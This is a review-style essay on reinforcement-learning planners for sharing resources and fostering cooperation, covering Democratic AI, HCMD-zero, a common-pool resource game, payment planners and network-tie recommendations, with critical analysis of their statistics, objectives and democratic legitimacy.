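| Votes for the learned rule against | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 10, 4, 4, 4 | 10, 6, 6, 6 | 10, 8, 8, 8 | All 10 |
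|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 57% | 70% | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| Libertarian | 62% | 67% | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 44% | 52% | 58% | 51% | 65% |
| Planner trained on rational players | 55% | 51% | 67% | 64% | 48% |

The narrow win over liberal egalitarian sharing depends heavily on the groups with equal endowments. Koster and colleagues report no reliable difference in the most unequal groups, where the learned rule got 47.4% of votes. That figure pools two conditions, and in the one with endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the rule lost with 162 of 372 votes. This is about 2.5 standard errors below half if all the votes were independent, but only about 1.2 if each group of four voted as a block, so the defeat may be due to chance. The overall result is also slightly uncertain, because the paper's total is 951 of 1,744 votes but its breakdown adds up to 951 of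 1,768. The second figure matches the number of participants and makes the share 53.8%.

When endowments are equal, libertarian and liberal egalitarian sharing are the same rule, yet the learned rule got 60% of the vote against one and 65% against the other. Differences of about five points between cells of this table therefore mean little.

The virtual players were good at predicting which rule would win, but not by how much. Against liberal egalitarian sharing, they gave the learned rule between 51% and 52% of the vote at every level of inequality, while its share of real votes ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%. Against libertarian sharing, the learned rule was more popular with real people than with the virtual players in all five conditions. A rule trained on imitations of people therefore won real elections, but the imitations would have predicted poorly where it would lose.

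The planner trained on rational players used no human data. Its simulated players knew the mechanism exactly and adjusted their giving to raise their own return. Under unequal endowments, the planner learned to pay mostly the three poorer players and little to the rich one. Real rich players soon stopped giving, and everyone, including the poor majority, ended up with less. Koster and colleagues conclude that human data may be crucial for this kind of design. The table supports a narrower claim, since human data brought a clear advantage at moderate inequality but little or none when endowments were equal or set at 10, 4, 4, 4.

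To test whether people could do better than the planner, the team trained 61 former players as referees, paid them £2 for every vote they won, and had each one divide the fund for a new group with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. The learned rule won 62.4% of these votes according to the published paper, and 63.3% according to the preprint. The human referees responded less to contributions than the learned rule did. They seldom gave the rich player a low payout, and they didn't sufficiently reward poor players who contributed a large share of their small endowments.

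The comparison between the human referees and the planner is weaker than it looks, because the referees had practised on three full games with virtual players, while the planner had trained on about ten million. Koster and colleagues reply that the referees brought a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair treatment, and could also remember earlier rounds, which the planner could not. But the strongest human rule tested was liberal egalitarian sharing, and the learned rule won only 52% of the vote against it at the same endowments.

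### The rule the planner learned

Koster and colleagues gave the planner no memory so that they could draw its whole policy as a map from contributions to payouts. The policy resembles liberal egalitarian sharing because it pays players according to the fraction of their endowment they give. The main difference is that a player who gives less than about half gets back almost nothing.

A simplified version with a sharp cutoff at half shows the effect. Suppose all four players have 10 coins, three give everything and the fourth gives 4. Under libertarian sharing, the fourth player ends with 12.4 coins, but would have had 16 by giving everything. Under the cutoff rule, the fourth player ends with the 6 coins they kept, and the others get 18.1 each. Players had to discover each rule by playing under it, and a large penalty is easier to notice than a small one. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include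 several of the same researchers, similarly suggest that the planner overpaid generous players so that people would learn sooner that giving pays.

The cutoff matters less when one player starts with 10 coins and the other three with 2 each, because the rich player can always keep 10 coins. This may be why the learned rule had no advantage over liberal egalitarian sharing in that case. The team's simulations had suggested that liberal egalitarian sharing was the best available rule for those endowments.

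The team describes the learned rule as a mixture of ideas from across the political spectrum, since it redistributes towards people who start with less and is harsh on those who don't contribute. That description is fair, but the redistribution came partly from the training setup, in which the planner competed against liberal egalitarian sharing and the vote formula measured payouts relative to endowments. The harshness towards free riders is more surprising, because the formula has no term for it.

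### Starting from random rules

A follow-up study, *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), tested how much of the result depended on such choices. It began with a planner that divided the fund at random, and it removed the researcher-made rivals from training. Groups of four played two games under the same version of the planner and voted for the one they preferred. The games differed only through chance variations in how people played, but those differences were enough to show which outcomes people liked.

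The researchers trained new virtual players on these games and replaced the fixed formula for votes with a simple model trained to predict them from the full record of a game. They then improved the planner by having it compete for virtual votes against copies of itself, and had new people play with the improved version. They stopped after seven cycles because the planner was barely improving. The data came from 1,242 games with 1,656 people and cost about $40,000. That was about a quarter of the number of games used to train the original virtual players.

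The planner arrived at nearly the same rule. With endowments of 10, 8, 8 and 8, for example, the fourth version still gave about 17% of the fund to a rich player who contributed nothing while the others contributed 2 coins each. By the seventh version, that share had fallen to 6.1%. The harshness towards free riders therefore doesn't depend on the original rival or vote formula. It could still depend on the game and the kind of people who played it, since both hardly changed.

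HCMD-zero also reduces the problem behind the Lucas critique, that people behave differently once the rules change. Fresh data in each cycle kept the virtual players close to how people behaved under the current rule. When predicting contributions in the fourth cycle, a model trained on the first two cycles had a normalised error of 23.3%, compared with 13.8% for a model trained on the first three.

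In the final test, new participants gave HCMD-zero 54.3% of votes against liberal egalitarian sharing. The p-value was just under 0.06, which falls short of the usual standard of significance. The two rules also produced similar contributions and a similar trade-off between the group's wealth and its inequality. HCMD-zero therefore matched a strong human design without being given one, but did not clearly beat it.

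A drawback of the method, which Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge, is that real people have to live under each unfinished rule, starting with a random one. This is harmless in a game with small stakes, but a government could not set taxes at random. The researchers suggest starting from a rule trained in simulation and restricting in advance which rules the planner may try.

### Training on simulated learners

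*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, instead uses no human data in training. In an inner loop, simulated players start from random habits and take ten learning steps, each player adjusting its giving to raise its own income. The planner then changes the mechanism in an outer loop. Its reward covers all ten steps, so it earns more from a rule under which players learn to cooperate quickly than from one that leads to the same behaviour more slowly.

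The planner's objective here is the average income of the four players. Each coin in the fund adds 0.6 coins to the group's total, whoever receives it, so this objective rewards contributions and ignores inequality. If everyone in the earlier example gives everything, a division of 16, 3.2, 3.2 and 3.2 scores the same as 6.4 each, whereas an objective based on winning votes would strongly favor the equal division.

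In tests with 236 human groups, with endowments in the ratio 10, 5, 4 and 3, the learned mechanism produced higher incomes than equal, random, libertarian and liberal egalitarian sharing. This seems to contradict the failure of the planner trained on rational players. One likely reason is the objective, since driving away the player who gives most can help a planner win votes but does not raise total income. The evidence is also weaker because the software made random choices for people who dropped out. The researchers later removed these choices, which made up 39% of all responses, but the people who stayed had still been reacting to them and may differ from those who left.

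### Whether votes measure values

Votes have advantages over an objective that researchers write themselves, since these players had experienced both rules, had money at stake and had no reason to misreport their preference. But their votes mostly reflected self-interest. In a questionnaire after the vote, the answer that best predicted a player's choice was which referee would make that player better off. Answers about fairness, cooperation and the good of the group also predicted votes, but much less strongly. Players knew their endowment and knew it would not change, so their votes show which rule suited people in their position rather than which rule people would choose before knowing whether they would be rich or poor.

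The questionnaire results warrant some caution. Players rated the learned rule as more transparent and predictable than strict egalitarian sharing, although no rule is easier to predict than an equal split. Perhaps they liked the learned rule and therefore rated it highly on every quality.

A vote also counts every preference equally, however strong it is. If three players each gain half a coin from a rule and the fourth loses five, the rule wins by three votes to one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk of a tyranny of the majority. They argue that it is less serious in their game because the minority is the rich player, as it would be in most societies. They add that designers could include protections for minorities in the planner's objective, much like those in constitutions.

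The first reply applies only to the case tested. The rich player had some protection because everyone else's income depended on that player's contributions, and the planner trained on rational players lost votes when it ignored this. A poor minority would not have this leverage. Some pilot groups had endowments of 10, 9, 8 and 3, but none of the reported elections had three rich players and one poor one, so the results don't show how a planner trained to win votes would treat the poor player. The second reply is sound, but it makes the method less appealing because someone other than the voters would have to decide which protections to add.

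The results also depend on who votes. The participants were crowdworkers in the UK and US who earned up to £8 for a session of 20 to 30 minutes. The software assigned endowments at random, so nobody had earned or inherited their advantage, and people might vote differently about money they had worked for. Tacchetti and colleagues recommend choosing affected groups more carefully, selecting representatives by lot and using voting rules that go beyond a simple majority.

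Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name "Democratic AI". They regard the method as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy involves far more than finding the most popular policy. They draw on several theories of democracy. Joseph Schumpeter saw it as a competition between leaders for the votes they need to govern. Robert Dahl stressed the organised groups that bring different interests into politics. In the deliberative tradition of Jürgen Habermas, citizens exchange reasons and may change their minds. Chantal Mouffe treats conflict and identity as legitimate parts of politics. A planner that adds up fixed preferences leaves out these parts of democracy.

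The point about deliberation is the most damaging because it affects the result as well as the label. Players in the game couldn't talk to each other, and nobody explained the sharing rules to them. A rich player might have accepted a lower payout after hearing the others' case, or the others might have accepted that the rich player needed a larger share. Koster and colleagues concede that people might respond differently to a rule if someone described it to them. In 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues also accepted the broader criticism, writing that training on votes offers only a limited version of democracy. They hope language technology will help people deliberate as well as vote.

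Votes and play can also mislead the planner if people know that they are training it. The evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) told some participants that their answers would train an AI that makes such proposals. Across five experiments, those participants changed their behaviour to teach the AI to be fair, even when they could not benefit from the training. They kept up the new behaviour in a later session, after they were told that their answers no longer trained anything.

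In three further experiments, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested whether this behaviour was calculated. Participants training an AI rejected unfair offers although they could have earned more by accepting them, which suggests intuition more than strategy. A sharing planner's data could therefore be skewed even if nobody is trying to manipulate the outcome. Virtual players trained on such data would punish unfairness more than people normally do, and the planner would learn a rule suited to those virtual players. Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk, and Tacchetti and colleagues note that the training process does not guarantee protection against it. The rule for bringing back a referee removed the incentive to vote insincerely within one session, but not the incentive to influence rules that will apply later.

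Koster and colleagues say explicitly that their results are not an argument for "AI government". They present Democratic AI as a research method for finding policies that people may like, and leave the decision to adopt one to elected representatives. Sætra and colleagues still worry that such methods make it easier to hand political questions to the companies with the data, computing power and expertise. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues point out that people also keep some control by choosing the rival policies that the planner must beat. HCMD-zero trains without those rivals, so designers who use it would need another way to keep that control, such as limiting which rules the planner can propose.

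## Allocating a shared resource so that people keep replenishing it

Selfish play did no lasting damage in the investment game behind Democratic AI. In a fishery or a forest, though, what people take this year leaves less to grow back for the next. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, built a game that works this way and trained a planner to run it. They then wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner and compared the two in games with human players. The rule did nearly as well as the planner, and players liked it better.

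### A pool that depends on what people return

Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round, the planner hands out units from the pool, and each player decides how many to return and keeps the rest as earnings. Whatever they return grows by 40%. The pool can never exceed 200 units, and it can't recover once it reaches zero.

Suppose the planner hands out all 200 units. To refill the pool, the players must return 200/1.4, or about 143, which leaves them 57 to keep. They can do this indefinitely, and over 40 rounds they earn about 2,290 units between them. If they keep everything in the first round, they earn 200 and the game ends.

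The preprint is inconsistent about the growth factor r. It gives r as 1.4 and multiplies returns by 1 + r, which would multiply them by 2.4. But r = 0.4 fits both the methods section, which multiplies returns by 1.4, and the instructions for a later experiment, which tell players that they can sustain the pool by keeping 29% of each offer.

### Free riders and poverty traps

The researchers' own mechanisms mix two ways of sharing. If R is the pool, cᵢ is what player i returned in the previous round and C is what all four returned, player i receives

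eᵢ = w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ/C.

With w = 1 everyone gets an equal share, and with w = 0 shares are proportional to what people returned. Shares are always equal in the first round.

Suppose four players each receive 50 units and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The pool is then 42 × 1.4 = 58.8 units, and the next offers are as follows.

| Returned last round | Equal (w = 1) | Half and half (w = 0.5) | Proportional (w = 0) |
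|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 28 | 14.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |

Under equal sharing, the most generous player gets the same offer as the two who returned nothing. As in the investment game, this encourages free riding because a player gets back only a quarter of 1.4, or 0.35, in the next round for each unit returned. Here, free riding also empties the pool.

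Proportional sharing removes this temptation. As long as the pool is below its cap, each unit a player returns brings them 1.4 units in the next round. But the two players who returned nothing now receive nothing, so they have nothing to return and can never rejoin. Players can also drop out gradually. If a player keeps half of every offer, the offers shrink by 30% a round, from 50 units to less than 1 in about 11 rounds. The game only accepts whole units, so the player can then no longer return anything.

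Proportional sharing may sustain the pool even if only one player is left. That player can keep 57 units a round, the same total that four players would have shared.

### Experiment 1

Unlike the vote-trained planner, this one has a memory of the whole game, receives the size of the pool as input, and is rewarded for the total that the four players keep over 40 rounds. It can also leave part of the pool undistributed. Koster and colleagues trained it on virtual players that imitated people from 537 earlier games.

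They then recruited 640 new people, in 160 groups, and gave 40 groups to each of four mechanisms.

| | Equal | Half and half | Proportional | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one player still active at round 40 | 5% of games | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| All four still active at round 40 | 5% of games | 30% | 0% | about 36% |
| Gini coefficient of earnings | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | just under 0.4 | just over 0.2 |

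Groups under the planner earned about 150% more on average than groups under proportional sharing, the best of the other three methods, but results varied widely between groups. Based on the reported test statistic, a randomly chosen planner group would out-earn a randomly chosen proportional-sharing group about 70% of the time.

Gini coefficients were low under equal and half-and-half sharing mainly because the pool had collapsed and nobody had earned much. The planner did not sustain the pool significantly longer than proportional sharing did, or keep significantly more players active than the half-and-half rule did. Its advantage was that it both sustained the pool and kept players active.

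The virtual players closely predicted these results, including how long pools lasted and how unequal earnings were. Their predictions were more accurate than those in Democratic AI, where virtual players correctly predicted which rule would win but not by how much.

### How the planner treated players

The planner shared more equally when the pool was large and rewarded contributors more when it was small. To check that the pool size was causing this, Koster and colleagues gave the planner false readings of the pool size in simulated games. When the reading was 90% too low, the planner behaved much like the proportional rule, and when the reading was too high, the planner shared more equally.

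The planner often cut players off, typically for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Under proportional sharing, a player who returned nothing never came back. The researchers compare the planner's approach to "generous tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games that punishes betrayal but soon forgives it.

They also found that the planner's offers were more closely related to what players returned in the same round than to what they returned in the round before. They interpreted this as coaxing, in which the planner first offers generously and people then respond. But part of the relationship may be mechanical, because nobody can return more than they were offered.

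One drawback was that the planner sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizable amount. Information in its memory may explain these exclusions, but those players could not have known the reason.

### A rule that players could understand

Koster and colleagues reduced the planner's behaviour to one idea, which is to share equally only when the pool is nearly full. They kept the earlier formula but let w depend on the pool:

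w = (R/200)^k.

The researchers tried about a hundred values of k on the virtual players. The highest earnings came from k = 22, which makes the rule very steep.

| Pool | Weight on equal sharing (w) | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 195 | 0.57 | 28 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

A gentler curve did worse in simulation because it readmitted players too early, with offers too small for them to take part properly.

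The rule punishes free riders but can let them recover. Suppose the pool is full and one player keeps all 50 units while the other three return 80% of theirs. The pool falls to 168, and the free rider is next offered 0.9 units. The others keep returning 80%, so the pool rises to 187 and the free rider is offered 11. If that player now returns 80% too, the pool fills up and everyone is back to 50. If the others had returned only the 71% needed to sustain a pool, it would have stayed at about 150 and the free rider would never have got back in.

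The rule is not incentive compatible in the way a second-price auction is. If the free rider in this example never returns anything, they receive 50, 0.9, 11 and 37 units in the first four rounds, a total of 99, while each of the others keeps about 44. A determined free rider could therefore exploit a generous group. The experiments show only that this did not happen often enough to ruin the results.

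In Experiment 2, 40 groups each played under proportional sharing, the new rule and the original planner. Both the rule and the planner produced higher earnings than proportional sharing, with no significant difference between them. The rule also produced more equal earnings than either alternative. Simulations with the virtual players had predicted that the rule would perform about as well as the planner, although the virtual players had not been trained on it.

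The researchers then trained new virtual players on data from all 990 games and used them to train a second planner. In Experiment 3, with 80 groups per mechanism, groups under this planner earned modestly more than groups under the simple rule. The test statistic implies that the planner group earned more in about 61% of pairings between the two. The rule had a larger advantage on equality, producing the more equal result in about 76% of pairings.

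### Why players preferred the simple rule

After Experiments 2 and 3, players rated the "manager" that had run their game. Players under the simple rule rated their manager as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation than other players rated theirs, and they were more willing to play under it again. Each group played under only one mechanism, so no player chose between them directly.

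It is also unclear what the players were responding to, because the two groups read very different descriptions before playing. Players under the simple rule read that the manager would give to everyone when the field had plenty of flowers (the units in the game's cover story) and would favour those who had returned the most when it had few. Koster and colleagues kept the planner's description vague on purpose, telling players only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

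So the simple rule might have been popular because players understood it, because it divided earnings more equally, or because it was less likely to cut off someone who had just contributed. An experiment that also gave some players the rule without the explanation could separate these causes. The result still matters for anyone choosing between the two current mechanisms, since few institutions could explain a neural network's decisions much better than the experiment did.

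### More money, less approval

Total earnings are a better objective here than they might seem. They ignore distribution, as does the objective in *The Good Shepherd*, so one might have expected a planner rewarded for them to find one reliable contributor and abandon the rest.

It did not, apparently because of how people play. In simulations, players left active alone returned more than the pool needed, and because the pool was capped, the excess was lost. With four active players, under the planner or the simple rule, the group kept close to the ideal 29%. Bringing people back therefore raised total earnings, with equality as a by-product. Among planner games that lasted 40 rounds, those with higher earnings were more equal, while under proportional sharing the higher-earning games were less equal.

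This depends more on the players than on the objective. If lone survivors had kept exactly 29%, the planner would have had no reason to readmit anyone. Earnings and equality also align only up to a point. When the researchers added a penalty for inequality to the planner's reward in simulation, equality improved but earnings fell. Experiment 3 shows a similar trade-off with real people, who gave better ratings to the mechanism that earned them less. Earnings therefore left out something the players cared about, although this isn't reward hacking, because players under the second planner did earn more.

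The objective also stops at round 40 and doesn't include the value of what remains in the pool. This did little visible harm in the game. In longer simulations, the first planner sustained the pool for 271 rounds on average, compared with 105 for proportional sharing, although the standard deviation was 251. A planner for an actual fishery would need some reward for the fish it leaves behind.

### Whether people value transparency in itself

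Research on other automated decisions suggests that people value explanations, and not only because explanations help catch mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems with randomly varied features. A meaningful explanation of the decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by 13 percentage points, the right to have a human review a rejection raised it by 16, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5.

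Applicants did not value these features more in systems that made more errors, although they should have if they wanted them only as protection against errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that this fits with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake, but acknowledge that their design leaves other explanations open. The choices were also hypothetical, whereas Koster's players had money at stake.

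Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly found across seven studies that people wanted interpretable systems whatever their accuracy. People considered interpretability more important when stakes were high and resources scarce, as they are in most decisions about allocating a commons, but they prioritized accuracy over interpretability. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, two 18-person citizens' juries in the UK each spent five days on the question. They favoured accuracy in healthcare but valued explainability at least as much in other settings.

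These findings make it plausible that players liked the simple rule partly because they could understand it. We can't tell from them how much money players would give up for a rule they could understand, and in Koster's game they had to give up little.

Other evidence suggests that explanation may matter less than control. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) describes a 2019 study of allocations from a fair-division website. People considered an allocation fairer when they could change it, but explaining the procedure and the outcome made no significant difference. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a field trial of an algorithm for dividing a shared budget, most participants accepted the procedure as fair without fully understanding it. Players couldn't contest offers from either the planner or the simple rule, so the experiments didn't test whether an appeal would have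 made the planner more acceptable.

People may also object to an automated allocator however clearly it is explained. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) found that people thought AI could allocate scarce resources more impartially than humans could, yet still preferred a human to decide. The distilled rule has an advantage here because a human official could apply it with a calculator.

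That also makes the mechanism easier to govern. Officials can debate whether an exponent of 22 is too harsh, lower it and predict what will change, which they can't do with a network's weights. Tacchetti and colleagues argue that transparency makes social policies more legitimate, and they warn that powerful systems may have to be less transparent. In this game, at least, little transparency had to be given up, because the mechanism found with a neural network doesn't need one to run.

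### Readable rules in larger groups

A rule that works for one pool shared by four people may not work for a larger economy. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates networks of 50 individuals in which each person shares a local pool with their neighbours, so the pools overlap. Individuals tend to copy neighbours who are doing better, and anyone who becomes too poor can no longer contribute.

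Of the two basic rules, equal sharing reduced cooperation to almost nothing, while proportional sharing kept about half the population cooperating but with high inequality (a Gini coefficient of about 0.65). On networks with a few highly connected hubs, a learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% and lowered the Gini coefficient to about 0.3.

Without guidance, the planner failed in all eight training runs. When it also learned by imitating simple rules, including one based on Koster's distilled rule, it succeeded in seven of eight. Imitating only the equal and proportional rules was not enough.

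Oin and colleagues also distilled their planner into a simpler rule, which depends on how rich a neighbourhood is and how many connections the person at its centre has. The rule mostly rewards contributions, but in some conditions it lets poorly connected people keep more of their own pool, and it shares more equally around rich hubs. On new networks and over much longer runs than in training, the planner's results got worse on some of the four types of network, but the rule's results did not. Simplifying the planner may have removed behaviour that suited only the networks it had trained on. No human participants have played this version, and people might not copy their neighbours as the simulated individuals do.

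Another approach is to search only among readable rules. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model writes mechanisms as computer code and improves them over many rounds. A separate step repairs any that break a basic requirement, such as resistance to strategic lying, but this reduces their performance somewhat. Because the rules are written as code, no one has to guess what a network has learned, although the people affected may still find the code hard to follow.

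### Repeated games, and what the experiments leave out

In the first three experiments, each group played only one game, so the planner might have succeeded only because players had not yet worked out how to beat it. In Experiment 4, 80 new groups played three games in a row, half under the second planner and half under proportional sharing. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The proportional groups also received instructions that explained the 29% limit.

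Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under proportional sharing. The test statistics imply that a planner group earned more than a proportional group in about 64% of pairings in the first game and 89% in the third. The proportional groups evidently needed more than knowledge of how to sustain the pool.

The growing gains are unusual. According to *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource*, earlier research found that people play repeated resource games less sustainably over time. The effects of gentler interventions also tend to fade. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave players a default amount to extract from a shared resource, and a low default reduced extraction only temporarily. A planner that adjusts its offers every round influences people more than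 a default they can ignore. But Experiment 4 did not include the simple rule, so nobody knows whether the rule's results would also improve with experience or whether players would learn to exploit it.

Three short games still give people much less practice than years of fishing the same waters. The participants were online workers in sessions of 15 to 35 minutes, and they could not talk to one another. The ban on talking matters because, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed, communities often manage shared resources by making and enforcing their own rules. Koster and colleagues deliberately studied the case where people can't do this, so their results don't show that a planner would do better than a group that can talk, or how it would affect rules a community already has.

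Players could take nothing from the pool unless the planner offered it to them, and few resource managers have that much control. In a real fishery, an excluded person might fish anyway. Exclusion also cost players very little money. If the pool is full and everyone keeps 29%, a player earns 14 units a round, worth about 11 pence, so a few rounds without an offer are only a nuisance. For someone who depends on the resource to live, even a brief exclusion could do lasting harm that a generous offer afterwards might not undo.

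## Payments, bots and suggested ties that raise cooperation in groups

The planner in the common-pool game decided what every player received and could exclude anyone for a few rounds. A less intrusive approach keeps the game's rules and either adds a payment or changes who plays with whom. Researchers have tested the payment planner described here only on simulated players, but they have tested changes of partner on people.

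### Paying for cooperation, then fining defection

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3, so the pair's total falls by 2.

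The planner sees both players' choices, then gives each player a bonus or fine of up to 3. Any amount above 1, such as 1.5, reverses a player's best reply.

| A player's payoff | No payment | Bonus of 1.5 for cooperating | Fine of 1.5 for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, other cooperates | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Defects, other cooperates | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Cooperates, other defects | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
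| Defects, other defects | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The planner's objective is the players' total payoff in the original game, minus a small charge for the size of its payments. Like the road toll, a payment affects that total only by changing what players do. Baumann and colleagues therefore let the planner look one step ahead. It calculates how a payment would change each player's next learning step, and how much that step would raise the total. If a player cooperates with probability p and the bonus is r, the player's learning step is proportional to

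p(1 − p)(r − 1).

Without a bonus this is negative, and the player drifts towards defection.

The planner first learned to reward cooperation and later to punish defection, because its objective counts both bonuses and fines as costs. At the start, each player cooperated 25% of the time, so a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating would cost an average of 0.375 per player per round, and a fine of 1.5 for defecting would cost 1.125. Once players cooperate 99% of the time, the bonus costs 1.485 and the fine costs 0.015.

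After 4,000 games, the probability that both players cooperated was 98.7%, compared with 0.004% without the planner. When the researchers switched the planner off and let the players keep learning for another 4,000 games, that probability fell to 0.48%. It stayed at 99.6% in Stag Hunt, a game in which nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. Sustaining cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires a permanent threat of fines, even if the planner rarely has to impose them.

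A planner that could only move money between the players still reached 91.4% mutual cooperation. This works because a transfer of more than 1 from a lone defector to the cooperator is enough to make cooperation the best reply. When the planner had to estimate payoffs from sampled games, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% and the average payment was more than four times as large. Even this version used the players' internal parameters, which nobody has for people. Baumann and colleagues suggest inferring them from behaviour but leave that to later work.

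### Bots that offer a way out

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) studied groups of people using bots that followed fixed rules. The 1,024 participants played 30 rounds in 64 groups of 16. Each person began with links to about four neighbours. To cooperate, a player paid 5 cents per neighbour, and each neighbour received 10 cents. Players had to cooperate with all their neighbours or with none.

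In every round, the software offered 5% of pairs a chance to make or break a tie. In most conditions the researchers also added 16 bots, each linked to one person. Some of these bots offered that person an extra chance to change a tie, which raised the share of pairs given a chance from 5% to 16%. People could decline. Each condition had eight groups.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
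|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a random tie | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to drop a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The random bots are the most useful comparison because they gave people as many extra chances to change ties as the bots that targeted defectors. The extra chances alone stopped the decline in cooperation, and cooperation rose when the bots aimed those chances at defectors. The groups that could drop defectors happened to start with the lowest cooperation, so their final lead of 11 points over the random condition probably understates the effect, although eight groups give only a rough estimate. Bots that only set an example, by always cooperating or by copying their neighbour's last move, did not stop the decline.

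In a second experiment, a single bot with five ties raised cooperation. It encouraged people to drop ties to defectors and, once someone had only cooperative neighbours, suggested a tie to another cooperator. By the later rounds, most of its suggestions were introductions, which had failed when bots used them from the start.

### A planner trained to recommend ties

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed rules with a learned policy, the planner. The game had the same costs, benefits and group size, but lasted 15 rounds. The planner saw the whole network and everyone's latest choice, then recommended ties to make or break, which players could accept or refuse. The planner trained for up to 50 million rounds on simulated players fitted to earlier human games.

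| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Fixed rule that separates cooperators from defectors | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Cooperation started at 69.5% on average, and only the learned planner raised it above that level. The fixed rule, modelled on the work of Shirado and Christakis, slowed the decline but didn't reverse it. This is at best a partial replication of their work, though the game was shorter and a central planner made the suggestions.

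The learned planner almost always recommended linking two cooperators and breaking any tie between two defectors. It treated mixed pairs less predictably, proposing 58% of the possible new ties between a cooperator and a defector and the removal of 50% of existing ones. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to link with cooperators in the first four rounds, compared with 0.9 in the last four.

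Cooperators therefore formed a densely connected core, while defectors tended to be at the edge with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. Defectors lost many of their ties, but the planner kept them in contact with cooperators, an approach McKee and colleagues call conciliatory.

Introducing defectors to cooperators had failed in the earlier experiment, where the bots only added ties. Shirado and Christakis found that people cooperated more when a larger share of their neighbours cooperated, but less when they had more neighbours. Cooperating costs 10 cents with two neighbours and 50 cents with ten. The learned planner succeeded by giving defectors small, cooperative neighbourhoods, whereas the earlier bots kept enlarging neighbourhoods and exposing cooperators to more defectors.

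Follow-up experiments support this explanation. Cooperation fell under a planner that matched the learned planner's number of ties but ignored people's choices, and it fell faster under one that connected people as densely as possible. In 14 new groups, a simple rule based only on the two players' choices and the round number did about as well as the neural network. Under this rule, the chance of recommending that a cooperator and a defector break their tie rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. As in the common-pool game, researchers needed the network to find the policy but could then apply it with a simple rule.

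The two experiments suggest different reasons why people cooperate. When bots helped people drop defectors, cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors, which fits the idea that ostracism makes defection unprofitable. With the learned planner, cooperation rose even though defectors' average payoff never fell below that of cooperators. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness or conformity also matters.

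Suggested ties may also last after the suggestions stop, unlike the effect of payments in the simulated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Nudging cooperation among agents in an experimental social network*, Jensen, Busch and colleagues (2023) suggested contacts only at the start of a laboratory game in which people sent each other costly, useful messages. People only partly followed the suggestions, but doing so raised their own and others' profits, and their relationships with the suggested contacts lasted.

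### When people know about the machine

Participants in Shirado and Christakis's main experiment did not know that the game included bots. In an extra condition, the researchers told people which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them, and cooperation still rose. This is encouraging, but a moderate loss of effect could easily go undetected with eight groups, and the researchers reported cooperation, not how often people took the advice. McKee and colleagues did not vary what people knew about the source of the recommendations, so their experiment can't show whether a machine label changes compliance.

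Labelling bots did reduce giving in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025). The experiment arranged two people and two bots in a ring, in which each player gave up to 10 tokens to the next after learning what that player had just given to someone else. The bots behaved identically in both conditions, but among the 2,192 participants, those who knew about the bots gave about half a token less, mainly because they gave less to bots.

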